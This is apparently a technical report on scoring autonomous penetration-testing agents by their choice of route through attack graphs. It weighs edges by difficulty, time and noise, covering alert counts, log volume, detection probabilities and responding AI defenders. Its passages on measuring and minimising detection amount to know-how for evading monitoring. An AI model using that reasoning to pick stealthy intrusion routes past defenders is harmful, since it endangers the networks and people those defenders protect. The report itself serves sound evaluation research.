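The scale normally runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human skill. A newcomer to security research can usually solve a challenge rated below 4, an experienced researcher one below 7, and an expert one below 9. The six capabilities have 21 parts, each with a table of descriptions to guide the rater. For the breadth of intelligence gathering, for example, a single scan of a known address scores 1, while a search through several kinds of source in more than one environment scores 5. Irregular also has a second person review the ratings before it uses a new test.

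To combine steps, Irregular takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials:

**combined score = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))**

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the *n* steps. The same formula combines the capabilities within a step. Two capabilities that each score 3.0 give a step score of 3.7, while capabilities scoring 3.0 and 1.9 give 3.2. The hardest capability or step therefore determines most of the combined score, and the others raise it a little. Irregular uses this formula because it treats each point on the scale as a "semi-exponential" increase in difficulty.

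Irregular designed the rule to rate whole test scenarios. This report applies it to an agent's choice of route, which Irregular has not proposed. Suppose one route has three steps that each score 3, and another has a single step that scores 5. Adding the scores gives 9 for the first route and 5 for the second, so the second has the lower total. Adding the exponentials of the scores instead gives 3 × e³ ≈ 60 for the first route and e⁵ ≈ 148 for the second. The first route now has the lower total, and an agent that takes the second has a cost ratio of about 2.5.

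The evaluator can build the subtraction in Irregular's formula into the weights by giving each edge the weight e^s − 1. The two routes then have total weights of 57 and 147, almost the same as before, but a step with a score of 0 now adds nothing. These weights add up along a route as minutes do, so Dijkstra's algorithm works on them without changes. The evaluator should calculate the ratio from these totals rather than from the combined scores, which are logarithms. The combined scores are about 4.1 and 5.0, and dividing them gives a ratio of only 1.2.

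### How much harder is one point?

The reversal depends on how much difficulty a point adds. The formula implies a factor of e, about 2.72. Other factors give these results:

| Factor per point | Three steps with a score of 3 | One step with a score of 5 | Ratio for the three steps | Ratio for the single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 32 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2.72 | 60 | 148 | 1 | 2.46 |
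| 4 | 192 | 1,024 | 1 | 5.33 |

The routes have equal weight when the factor is √3, about 1.73. If the factor per point is smaller, the single hard step is the better choice.

Some evidence supports an exponential scale in general. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) presented an earlier system that covered only finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular used it to rate 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, a hacking competition with 2,073 registered teams. The score explained about 72% of the variation in the logarithm of the time until the first team solved a challenge, and about 83% in the logarithm of the number of teams that solved it. If the logarithm of the time rises linearly with the score, each extra point multiplies the time by a constant factor. That factor depends on the slope of the line, which these percentages don't measure.

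An evaluator can estimate the factor by timing experts on a sample of steps. If steps with a score of 3 take a median of 2 hours and steps with a score of 5 take 18 hours, a two-point increase multiplies the time by 9, so each point multiplies it by 3. Competition times are a poor substitute because, as Irregular points out, teams choose when to start on a challenge, some solutions need hours of computing, and different competitions attract teams of different strength.

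Small rating errors also matter more after exponentiation. With a factor of e, an error of half a point multiplies or divides a step's cost by 1.65. If a second rater gave the hard step in the example a 4 instead of a 5, its cost would fall to 55 and the route that uses it would again be the cheaper one. The evaluator should therefore have at least two people rate every edge and report the cost ratio for several factors.

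Some parts of SOLVE+ don't transfer well to routes. If the evaluator weights noise separately, they should leave operational security out of the difficulty weight to avoid counting the effort of avoiding detection twice. Irregular leaves out ordinary programming because other tests cover it, so an edge that needs a lot of programming will get too low a weight. The planning score applies to a whole operation. Irregular divides it by 5 and adds it to the combined score, which multiplies the exponentiated cost by up to e², about 7.4. This factor cancels out of the ratio if all routes need equally good planning. A long route through many systems probably needs more planning than a short one, but the extra cost doesn't belong to any single edge. The evaluator would therefore have to find several cheap routes and then adjust their totals.

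Irregular said of the earlier system that raters must also know a challenge's flaw to rate it, because how hard a flaw is to find depends on what it is. An evaluator therefore couldn't have rated Zero Energy's edges in advance.

### Total difficulty or the hardest step

An evaluator can also score a route by its hardest step, which indicates how skilled the attacker must be to complete it. Adding up the difficulty of every step instead estimates how much work the attacker has to do.

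The two methods give different results for long, easy routes. With the weight e^s − 1, a step with a score of 3 has a weight of 19 and a step with a score of 5 has a weight of 147. Seven of the easier steps add up to less than the hard one, and eight add up to more. If routes are judged by their hardest step, a route of 50 easy steps is still easier than the single hard one. That ranking is right for an attacker who could never manage the hard step, but wrong for an expert who could do it in an afternoon.

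Scoring by the hardest step needs only the order of the grades, so an evaluator who has only low, medium and high can still use it. It is also easy to compute, even when an action has several prerequisites. The evaluator first allows only edges graded low and checks whether the attacker can reach the goal, then adds the next grade up until the attacker can. Steps shared by several branches don't distort the result, because counting a step twice doesn't change which step is hardest.

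The result is still a grade, though, and grades can't be meaningfully divided, just as they can't be meaningfully added. An evaluator can report that an agent's route needed a high-grade step when a medium-grade route was available, but not that the agent's route was 1.5 times as hard. The measure also ignores waste, so an agent that adds ten unnecessary medium steps to a medium-grade route gets the same result as one that adds none.

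Irregular's formula lies between the two methods but is closer to scoring by the hardest step. Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a ten-step operation based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, and the whole operation scored 5.4, of which planning contributed 0.84. From these figures, the hardest step works out to about 30% of the exponentiated cost of the steps. In an earlier announcement, Irregular warned that the combined score could be misleading and recommended looking at the separate capability scores.

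### Time to compromise

Some attack-graph models measure difficulty directly as the time an attacker would need for each step. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) uses the Meta Attack Language (MAL), in which a modeller can give each step a time to compromise, expressed as a probability distribution. This time represents the effort of getting past that part of the system. Unlike the running times in the previous section, it can include time spent working out how to do the step.

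In one experiment, Nyberg and colleagues converted these times into numbers of attempts. If a step has an expected time of 8 units, each attempt succeeds with probability 1 ÷ 8, so the step takes 8 attempts on average. Most attempts took one point off the attacker's score, so steps with longer expected times tended to lower it more. An attacker they trained by reinforcement learning finished 15 unfamiliar networks with an average score of −301, compared with −717 for a breadth-first search.

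These scores include rewards for reaching the goals, so their ratio of 2.4 isn't the ratio of the costs. If the goals were worth 200 points, the costs would be 501 and 917, a ratio of 1.8. Calculating a cost ratio for either attacker also requires finding the cheapest set of steps that reaches all the goals, using the expected times as edge weights.

With the whole distribution, the evaluator can calculate the chance that an exploit finishes within a time limit, which the average alone doesn't show. Suppose one exploit always takes 6 hours, and another takes 1 hour in 80% of cases and 21 hours in the rest. The second has the lower average, 5 hours, but an attacker with only 10 hours should choose the first, because the second would run out of time in 20% of cases.

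The main difficulty is finding realistic times. Nyberg and colleagues based their networks on inventory data from a cyber range with 37 virtual machines, but they didn't test how well the simulator predicts attacks on that range. They also note that the chance of success depends on the attacker's skill, so a time to compromise, like a number of expert hours, has to be given for a specific attacker.

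### Difficulty as the agent sees it

Agents can also estimate difficulty themselves during a run. PentestGPT v2, the agent that Deng and colleagues built to avoid wasting effort on unpromising branches, calculates an index for each branch of its attack:

**difficulty index = 0.3 × remaining steps + 0.3 × (1 − confidence) + 0.2 × context used + 0.2 × (1 − success rate)**

All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. The model estimates the number of remaining steps, and the program rescales the estimates from 0 for the shortest branch to 1 for the longest. Confidence reflects the evidence so far, with 1.0 for a working password and 0.3 for a guess. Context used is the share of the model's context window that is already full, and the success rate covers earlier attempts on the same branch. The agent gathers more information when the index is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between,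 the model decides which to do. If the index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the branch.

This index is useful for choosing what to do next, but it wouldn't work as an edge weight. Suppose a branch has 0.5 for remaining steps, 0.5 for confidence and 0.1 for success rate. Its index is 0.50 when the context is 10% full and 0.62 when it is 70% full. At the higher value, the agent switches from choosing freely to gathering information, although the network hasn't changed. The index also changes when the agent discovers a longer or shorter branch elsewhere, because the program rescales the step estimates.

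The estimates are more reliable for ranking than as absolute numbers. In a pilot study of 50 runs, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, a large error given that attacks on the same kind of network typically take 5 to 10 steps. But their rank correlation with the true numbers was 0.71. The agent also can't tell a difficult branch from an unfamiliar one. On a practice machine called PlayerTwo, it correctly identified a custom game protocol as a target, failed three times to find a flaw in it, and abandoned the only branch that led to the goal.

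An evaluator can still use the index to explain a poor cost ratio. If the log shows that the agent rated the cheapest route as harder than the one it took, the agent found the better route but ranked it wrongly. If the cheapest route never appears among the agent's branches, the agent didn't find it.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Expert hours and SOLVE+ scores measure difficulty for people, but an action that is hard for a person may be easy for a model, or the reverse. An agent could therefore take the route that is easiest for it and still get a poor cost ratio. Irregular accepts that the two kinds of difficulty may diverge significantly in future, but it rates tests by human difficulty because difficulty for models is a less established idea.

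In some tests, human difficulty grades have matched how hard the targets were for a model. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a 2025 season of Hack The Box, a platform that publishes practice machines and grades them by difficulty. The agent broke into all eight machines with the two lowest grades, two of the three graded "hard" and neither of the two graded "insane". Thirteen machines is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the human grades also fitting the model.

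Agents fail at individual steps in less human ways. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five agents and found that in 42% of them the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. Often it had worked out the right attack but typed the command incorrectly. Giving one agent better instructions for its tools raised its success rate on a set of web challenges from 27% to 38%. The difficulty of an edge for a model therefore depends partly on the harness, and improving the harness can make the edge easier even if the target network doesn't change.

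One reply to the objection is to set the weights by testing a panel of models. The evaluator starts each model at each edge, with everything the action requires, and records the average effort it needs, including failed attempts. The models' weaknesses can affect the score only if they are uneven across edges. If every model is twice as slow as it could be on every edge, the total weight doubles for both the agent's route and the cheapest route, so the ratio doesn't change.

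Those weaknesses make the method circular, because the models used to set the weights resemble the agents being scored. Suppose a network has two routes, and two panel models need 10 and 12 units of effort for route X and 5 each for route Y. A new agent needs only 2 for X and 5 for Y, so it takes X, the easier route for it. The panel's average effort is 11 for X and 5 for Y, which gives the agent a ratio of 2.2. If the agent joins the panel, the average for X falls to 8 and the ratio to 1.6. If four such agents join the original two models, both routes average 5 and the same run gets a perfect ratio of 1. The score therefore depends on how many panel members share the agent's strengths.

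Leaving each agent out of its own panel doesn't solve this, because closely related models may remain on the panel and each agent would be scored with different weights. A better choice is a fixed panel of older models that aren't being compared. Its scores stay comparable over time, but its difficulty estimates go out of date, and it may provide no weight for the most interesting edges. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the routes through that range probably include at least one edge that it can't cross.

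Expert hours are the better main weight because human experts aren't among the agents being scored, which avoids the circularity. The evaluator can also report a ratio based on a fixed panel. An agent that does badly by expert hours but well by the panel's weights may have chosen a route that suits models better than people.

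## Weighting edges by noise

Expert hours don't measure how visible a route is to defenders, because an easy exploit can set off dozens of alerts and a hard one can leave a single log line. In 2011, Sarraute, Richarte and Lucangeli Obes listed the possible costs of an attack action, four of which concern noise: network traffic, log lines, alerts and traceability (how easily a defender can follow the attack back to its source). An evaluator can count the first three for each action, but traceability depends on the whole route, so it can't be an edge weight.

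On the example network, routes P, Q and R raise 8, 12 and 2 alerts on average. With alerts as the weight, their cost ratios are 4, 6 and 1.

### Alerts, log lines and the chance of detection

Three units are in practical use, and each needs different equipment on the range.

| Unit | What the range needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | Sensors, a fixed set of detection rules, and a way to tell which action caused each alert | Changes with the rules |
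| Log volume | Central log collection and a measurement of the normal volume | Treats every line as equally revealing |
| Probability of detection | Sensors, a definition of "detected" and many repeated runs | Expensive to estimate |

An alert count is useful only if the evaluator knows what caused the alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) uses data sets that label every alert as attack or benign. The researchers left out one set of alerts from Suricata, a program that watches network traffic, because the attack had caused only two of about 130,000. A raw count of that set would have measured almost only background activity.

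Edge weights need a finer label that identifies the action behind each alert. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) matched the rules of Wazuh, a monitoring system, to attack steps by hand. It used a week of alerts from a range where an attack tool and simulated users were both active, and it assigned most alerts to an attack step regardless of what had caused them. That suits a defender who doesn't want to miss anything, but an edge weight based on it would count alerts set off by ordinary users against the attacker. A cleaner method is to run a script for each edge, as for timing, on a freshly reset range with the simulated users switched off. For an agent's own run, the evaluator can match the times of the alerts to the times in the agent's log.

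Log volume can be measured without detection rules, but its background is much larger. The simulated company in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) has 200 employees and 35 log sources, which produce 415,040 events a day, or about 17,300 an hour. An hourly variation of 2% would be about 350 events, enough to hide an action that adds 100. The simulator can generate the same period twice, first without and then with an added feature, and the second version keeps every event from the first and adds only the new ones. If the feature is an attack, subtracting the first count from the second gives the attack's exact log volume. Nobody can repeat a day that precisely on a live range, so an evaluator there has to average over several runs with and without the attack.

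A range without monitoring, such as AISI's ranges of July 2026, provides no data for noise weights. Setting every noise weight to zero would be a mistake, because it would treat unmeasured noise as absent.

The evaluator can sometimes fix this afterwards. *Hybrid Intrusion Detection and Prediction multiAgent System HIDPAS* (2009) used alerts that RealSecure, a detection program, had produced from replayed traffic of an attack staged in 2000. An evaluator who has saved a run's traffic and logs can likewise apply detection rules to them later.

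### From detection probabilities to weights

Before estimating a probability of detection, the evaluator has to define detection, because a rule can fire without anybody reading the alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* therefore distinguishes between attacks, alerts and dossiers. A dossier holds all the alerts on one user or machine within 24 hours, and it is what an analyst opens. If a language model sorting the alerts wrongly closes one, the defender may still have others from the same attack. The paper also measures what share of attacks a detector catches before its false alarms exceed a set number a day. Without such a limit, a detector could catch every attack by flagging everything.

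An evaluator can't use a detector's confidence as the probability of detection. The defender in *ZERO-APT* (2026) is a language model that reads Windows event logs in one-minute windows and gives each judgement a confidence from 0 to 100. A confidence of 80 doesn't mean that the model detects the action 80% of the time. To measure that rate, the evaluator has to repeat the action and count the detections. Detection also depends on the defender's settings. At the weakest setting, the defender has no signature rules and the logs include ordinary activity, while at the next it has four rules and clean logs. If it detects more attacks at the second setting, the cause could be the rules or the cleaner logs.

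Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, show how to turn detection probabilities into weights that add up along a route. Their model describes intruders moving through a physical site, with sensors on corridors and other links, but the mathematics is the same for an attack graph. If detections on different edges are independent, the chance of passing unseen is a product:

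**chance of passing unseen = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Here p₁ to pₙ are the detection probabilities of the edges. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each edge gets this weight:

**edge weight = −ln(1 − p)**

Suppose a route has three edges with detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The chance of going undetected is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The weights are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.357, which add up to 0.685, and e^−0.685 is again 0.504. Because no weight is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the best chance of going undetected, provided each action has only one prerequisite.

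Adding the edges' detection probabilities can pick the wrong route. Suppose one route has a single edge of 0.55 and another has two edges of 0.3 each. The sums are 0.55 and 0.6, so the first route looks less visible. But the second route's true detection probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, which is lower than 0.55. Logarithmic weights rank the routes correctly, giving 0.80 for the first and 0.71 for the second.

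An edge with a detection probability of 1 has an infinite weight, and Lin and colleagues remove such edges from the graph. An evaluator with only a few trials should be slower to do that. If the defender detected an action in all ten test runs, the estimated probability is 1, but an action with a true probability of 0.74, and therefore a weight of 1.35, would also be detected in all ten runs about one time in twenty.

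### A ratio of 3.3 is not 3.3 times the risk

Suppose an agent's route has a detection probability of 0.9 and the least visible route has one of 0.5. The agent is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be detected. The logarithmic costs are 2.30 and 0.69, a ratio of 3.3, which relates the chances of passing unseen. As with the success probabilities in the previous section, the cost ratio works as an exponent. The agent's chance of passing unseen is the best available chance raised to the power of 3.3, and 0.5^3.3 is about 0.1.

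The two ratios are nearly equal when the probabilities are small. For detection probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio of the risks is 2 and the ratio of the logarithmic costs is 2.01. The ratios differ more as detection becomes likely, because a probability can't exceed 1 but its logarithmic cost has no upper limit.

Alert counts behave like logarithmic costs under one simple model. Assume that the number of alerts on a route follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, and that the defender notices each alert with the same probability, independently of the others. The logarithmic cost of a route is then its average number of alerts multiplied by that probability. The probability cancels out of the cost ratio, so P's ratio is 4 however attentive the defender is. The risks depend on it heavily:

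| Route | Average alerts | Cost ratio | Detection chance if the defender notices 10% of alerts | Detection chance if the defender notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 18% | 63% |
| P | 8 | 4 | 55% | 98% |
| Q | 12 | 6 | 70% | 99.8% |

P is about three times as likely as R to lead to detection if the defender notices one alert in ten, but only 1.6 times as likely if the defender notices half. An evaluator who reports a noise ratio should include the detection probabilities next to it, since readers will almost certainly mistake the noise ratio for a ratio of risks.

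### Where the simple sum fails

Real alerts are rarely independent. An analyst reads them together, and several alerts that mean little separately can reveal an attack. If the evaluator doesn't know how the detections are related, the probability of detection for the whole route is at least the largest probability on any one edge and at most the sum of them all. For the route with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, that gives a range of 30% to 60%, and the independent calculation gives 49.6%. The range is wide, but two routes can still be ranked if their ranges don't overlap.

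Grouping alerts also reduces the count. In *Hybrid Intrusion Detection and Prediction multiAgent System HIDPAS*, RealSecure produced 922 alerts from the five phases of the attack, and the researchers merged them into 17 types. The cost is 922 if an analyst has to deal with each alert, but closer to 17 if repeats of the same alert add no new information.

Counting alert types makes the cheapest route harder to find. Suppose one action raises alerts of types 1 and 2, and the next raises types 2 and 3. Adding their weights gives 4, but the route raises only three types of alert. This is the same error as counting a shared foothold twice, and to avoid it the search has to track which alert types the attacker has already raised as well as what the attacker holds. With 17 types, that multiplies the number of possible sets by up to 2¹⁷, about 131,000. On a large range it may be more practical to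 list a few dozen quiet routes and count the distinct alert types on each.

Repetition causes the same problem for probabilities. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of detection and an agent repeats it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the defender has a 99.4% chance of detecting at least one. But if the 5% is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the installed rules cover the action at all, the chance of detection is still 5% after 100 attempts. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by repeating the action on the range, and should weight a burst of repeats as a single action with its own measured probability.

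The weights also depend on the sensors and rules used to measure them. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* uses separate sets of alerts for a single simulated attack, drawn from different detection systems including Wazuh and Suricata, and analyses each set on its own. Adding the sets together would count some actions once for every product installed. Rules also change over time. *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) describes a test network called SOCBED, whose files include a frozen copy of the Suricata rules because the official site generally doesn't offer old versions for download. The researchers ran their scenarios ten times on each of two host computers, with default and with recommended logging settings, and report the mean and standard deviation of the number of alerts for each rule. An evaluator who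 publishes a noise ratio should include a similar table with one row per edge.

If the sensors change between runs, there may be no fixed set of edge weights that describes the average. Lin and colleagues give an example in which every route has two stages, and each stage offers branch 0 or branch 1. A coin toss decides whether the sensors, which never miss, cover branch 0 in both stages or branch 1 in both. Each edge therefore has a detection probability of 0.5, and adding logarithms gives every route a 25% chance of passing unseen. The true chance is 50% for the two routes that keep to one branch number and zero for the two that switch. Lin and colleagues prove that no other weights would give all four routes the right chances. Because the evaluator knows which sensors were on in each run, they can calculate a separate reference cost for each set-up and pool the ratios as if they came from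 different networks.

### Routes with no noise

If the quietest route raises no alerts, the reference cost is zero and the cost ratio is undefined. This is likely to happen often, since most rule sets have gaps. Adding a small constant to both costs avoids dividing by zero, but the score then depends heavily on the constant. For an agent that raised 8 alerts, adding 1 gives a ratio of 9, and adding 0.1 gives 81.

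The difference score is better here because it shows that the agent raised 8 more alerts than necessary. An alert limit also works with a reference of zero, and an evaluator can use one when comparing agents on several weights too.

Even if the quiet route triggers no alerts in ten test runs, its true chance of detection could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a logarithmic cost of 0.30. If an agent's route has a logarithmic cost of 2.4, its ratio is therefore at least 2.4 ÷ 0.30 = 8, and the evaluator can report "8 or more". More test runs without an alert would raise this minimum, even if neither route changed.

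### Honeypots and warnings on AgentCyberRange

Honeypot alerts are particularly clear because legitimate users have no reason to touch a honeypot. The cheapest route touches none, so the reference is again zero and the evaluator should report a count instead of a ratio.

Liu and colleagues observed that the agents on AgentCyberRange repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, but they publish no counts of either. We therefore can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.5 was noisier than Claude Opus 4.7, or whether successful runs were quieter than failed ones. Counts would also need a baseline, because even an agent that chose hosts at random would often pick one off the attack chain. Of the 156 hosts, 113 are off the chain, including supporting services as well as decoys, so a random choice would land on one of them 72% of the time overall, and between 67% and 83% depending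 on the network.

The agents' instructions probably contributed to the noise. The example prompt for the network tasks instructs the agent to "iterate aggressively" and use as much of its 500-step budget as possible, and it states that reaching more hosts usually scores better than full control of one. It doesn't mention honeypots or alerts. On some of the networks, a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans, so noise could set an agent back there, but the score doesn't penalize it. The finding is good evidence that these agents were noisy under these instructions, but weak evidence of how noisy they would be if the evaluator had told them that alerts would affect the score.

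### When the defender responds

A defender who acts on an alert changes the attack graph during the run. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measured the effect by running an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 with and without defending agents. Two scenarios came from CYBER RANGES, a firm that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. In both, the defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start.

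In the first of these scenarios, a company network, the attacker compromised 11 hosts in 4 hours 11 minutes when there was no defender. Against a defender running the same model, it compromised 6 hosts and took 12 hours 9 minutes, 2.9 times as long. The defender detected 6,192 login attempts and blocked the attacker's address, but the attacker still gained control of the company's user accounts. The defender had left default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords it had just set, so it accidentally added an edge to the graph while removing others.

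In the second scenario, a military exercise with two linked organisations, the attacker had taken over 16 hosts without opposition in about 48 hours over five sessions. With the defender present, the monitoring system recorded 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The defender had shut the attacker out after 48 minutes, and the attacker took over no hosts in almost seven hours. It never completed a route, so a score based only on successful routes would leave out those alerts. The 4,157 alerts can't be compared with the 6,192 login attempts in the other scenario, because one alert may cover many attempts.

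Early detection didn't guarantee a good defence. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the company network, it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But it didn't change the passwords that mattered and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 hosts in 4 hours 45 minutes, nearly the same result as with no defender. A detection probability wouldn't have predicted this, because it doesn't account for what the defender does after noticing the attacker.

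The researchers also tried different placements of the defenders on two networks from MHBench, an open test platform, in sessions of one hour. The table gives the number of flags the attacker captured:

| Defence | 6-host network (6 flags) | 30-host network (30 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one host | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the host |
| One defender on every host | 0 | 0 |
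| One defender controlling all hosts | 0 | 0 |

On the 30-host network, the defenders blocked incoming connections on every machine before the attacker could establish itself. This made all the servers unreachable, which in a real company would also have stopped the employees from working. The graph had no route left to the goal, so no cost ratio existed for any attacker. The zeros on this network therefore don't measure how well the defenders detected intrusions.

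If the defender responds to alerts, the cheapest route depends on those responses, and a defender based on a language model may respond differently in every run. To calculate a noise ratio, the evaluator should let the defender watch, and should record its decisions without carrying them out. The graph then stays fixed, and the record still shows when the defender would first have acted and how much of its route the agent had completed by then. Runs against a defender that acts are also worth doing, but they produce success rates and times, each of which should be reported with the defender and head start used.

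## How the choice of weight changes the ranking

Suppose three agents attack the example network. Agent X takes route P, agent Y takes route Q and agent Z takes route R. All three reach the goal without a single failed attempt or side trip. Their cost ratios are:

| Weight | X (route P) | Y (route Q) | Z (route R) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | X, Y, Z |
| Time (minutes) | 2.5 | 1 | 4.17 | Y, X, Z |
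| Difficulty (expert hours) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 | Z, Y, X |
| Noise (alerts) | 4 | 6 | 1 | Z, X, Y |

The ranking depends on which weight the evaluator chooses. The four weights give four different rankings, and every agent comes first in at least one and last in at least one.

These differences come from the agents' choice of route, not from how well they followed it, because each agent's total cost equals its route cost. An agent that makes mistakes on a low-cost route can still have a lower total cost than one that makes none on a high-cost route. If Y had needed two attempts at every action, its run would have taken 48 minutes, still less than X's 60, but its alerts would have doubled to 24, three times as many as X raised.

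### Reversals in robot navigation

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem with SPL, which compares the length of a robot's path with the shortest possible length. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, point out that the shortest path need not be the fastest, because a robot that hugs every corner may have to keep stopping to turn. They proposed a score with times in place of lengths:

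**SCT = S × T ÷ max(C, T)**

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time in which it could have reached the goal.

They trained two kinds of simulated robot with the same top speeds. One could only drive straight or turn on the spot, while the other could also drive in curves. They compared only the 87% of test runs that every version of both robots completed, so that differences in success rate would not affect the scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the stop-and-turn robot scored about 95 on SPL and the curving robot about 90. On SCT, the stop-and-turn robot scored about 72 and the curving robot between 88 and 94, depending on the version.

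A small test with a real robot in an apartment gave the same result. Each version ran three times on each of two routes. The stop-and-turn version averaged 74 seconds over 6.8 metres and scored 91 on SPL and 37 on SCT. The curving version averaged 48 seconds over 7.0 metres and scored 89 on SPL and 57 on SCT. The SPL gap is smaller than the variation between trials, so only the time difference is convincing, and the simulation is better evidence that the ranking truly reverses.

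Yokoyama and colleagues calculated the fastest time for a robot that can drive in curves and used it for both robots, so the stop-and-turn robot could rarely get a perfect score. An evaluator of intrusion agents must likewise choose whether to use the same reference for two agents when one's harness lacks a tool that the other's has. A shared reference shows how much the missing tool worsens the ratio, but a bad ratio may then be due to the missing tool rather than the model.

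In training, the robots were usually rewarded for getting closer to the goal along the shortest path. When Yokoyama and colleagues phased out this reward, the SCT of one curving robot rose from 90.4 to 93.7 on the runs that all versions completed, while the stop-and-turn robot's score hardly changed. Intrusion agents trained on a benchmark's score will probably also learn to take routes that score well under its choice of weight.

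A more recent case compares distance with the number of actions. In *ADAPT*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested robots that find their way to a sound in dark factories. Each action moves the robot 1.5 metres forward or turns it by 18 degrees, so turning adds actions but no distance. In unfamiliar factories with realistic echoes, the MAGNet system scored higher than SoundSpaces on SPL, which uses distance (30.3 to 27.2), but lower when the score used actions instead (12.7 to 16.2).

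Dividing each system's scores by its success rate (40.7% for MAGNet and 34.4% for SoundSpaces) explains the swap. In successful runs, MAGNet's average inverse ratio was 0.74 for distance and 0.31 for actions, against 0.79 and 0.47 for SoundSpaces. MAGNet was therefore less efficient by both measures, but its higher success rate made up for the small deficit in distance, though not for the large one in actions. Huang and colleagues' own system, ADAPT, came first on both scores.

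Two weights can also produce the same ranking but different gaps between agents. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) compares two penetration-testing agents, TermiAgent and VulnBot, on realistic targets that both broke into. TermiAgent used 7.43% as much money as VulnBot and 18.67% as much time, which makes it about 13 times as efficient with money and 5 times as efficient with time. The money figure uses each agent's cheapest successful attempt on a machine, and the time figure uses its quickest. These may be different attempts, so possibly no single run achieved both. Ratios for several weights should all be calculated from the same run of each agent.

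### References that don't match the weight

Every weight needs its own reference cost. Suppose an evaluator calls route P "the optimal route" because it has the fewest actions, then uses it as the reference for noise as well. P raises 8 alerts, but the quietest route raises only 2.

| Agent | Alerts | Correct ratio (÷ 2) | Ratio with the wrong reference (÷ 8) | Wrong inverse ratio, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
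| X | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Z's ratio of 0.25 looks suspicious, although the evaluator may waste time searching for a shortcut that doesn't exist. X's ratio of 1 is more dangerous because it looks normal even though X raised four times as many alerts as necessary. A cap gives X and Z the same score, which removes the only warning sign. Without the cap, the ranking on one network is still correct, but ranking the agents by their mean ratio over several networks can put them in the wrong order, as it can when the graph lacks a route.

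Published metrics contain this mistake too. *Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation* (2020) defines success weighted by number of actions, the kind of score on which MAGNet lost. Its reference is the number of actions on the *shortest* path, but another path may need fewer. Yokoyama and colleagues criticise a metric of this kind for that reason. Suppose the shortest path takes 20 forward moves and 12 turns, and a straighter but slightly longer one takes 22 moves and 4 turns. The reference is 32 actions, although 26 are enough. Because the score is capped, a robot gets a perfect score on either path.

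Khubiev, Kholodov and Petrenko (2026) avoid the error in *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation*. They test search programs on attack graphs and rerun Dijkstra's algorithm whenever they change the graph or its costs. On a published graph of the 3CX supply-chain attack, they used three sets of costs, two targets and five versions of the model, which required 30 separate references. The procedure is right, but the costs are invented, so the results don't show which route a real attacker would prefer. They also distinguish between removing an edge, which eliminates the routes that use it, and changing its cost, which only changes how routes compare.

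Using the best route under one weight as the reference for another is even worse when several routes tie. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026), which models physical break-ins, gives an intruder four routes to a data centre. All four take 9.5 minutes and differ only in a second, unitless cost. Measured by time, each route has a ratio of 1. If an evaluator used "the fastest route" as the reference for the second cost, the reference would be whichever of the four the program happened to return.

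### Units and fixed overheads

Changing a weight's unit doesn't change the ratio. In seconds, X's route takes 3,600 and the reference is 1,440, so the ratio is still 2.5. Adding a constant to both costs does change it. If every run begins with 60 minutes of starting the harness and scanning the network, and the evaluator includes that hour in both costs, X's ratio falls to (60 + 60) ÷ (24 + 60) = 1.43.

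| What the evaluator adds | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 1 | 4.17 |
| 60 minutes to both costs | 1.43 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 60 minutes to the agents' costs only | 5 | 3.5 | 6.67 |
| 40 minutes per action to both costs | 1 | 1.03 | 1.86 |

Adding an overhead to both costs pulls every ratio towards 1, so the agents all look better and more alike. Adding it only to the agents' costs makes even Y look wasteful, although Y took the fastest route. Neither changes the agents' order on a single network. The difference score is a useful check because a shared overhead doesn't affect it. X takes 36 minutes longer than necessary with or without the extra hour.

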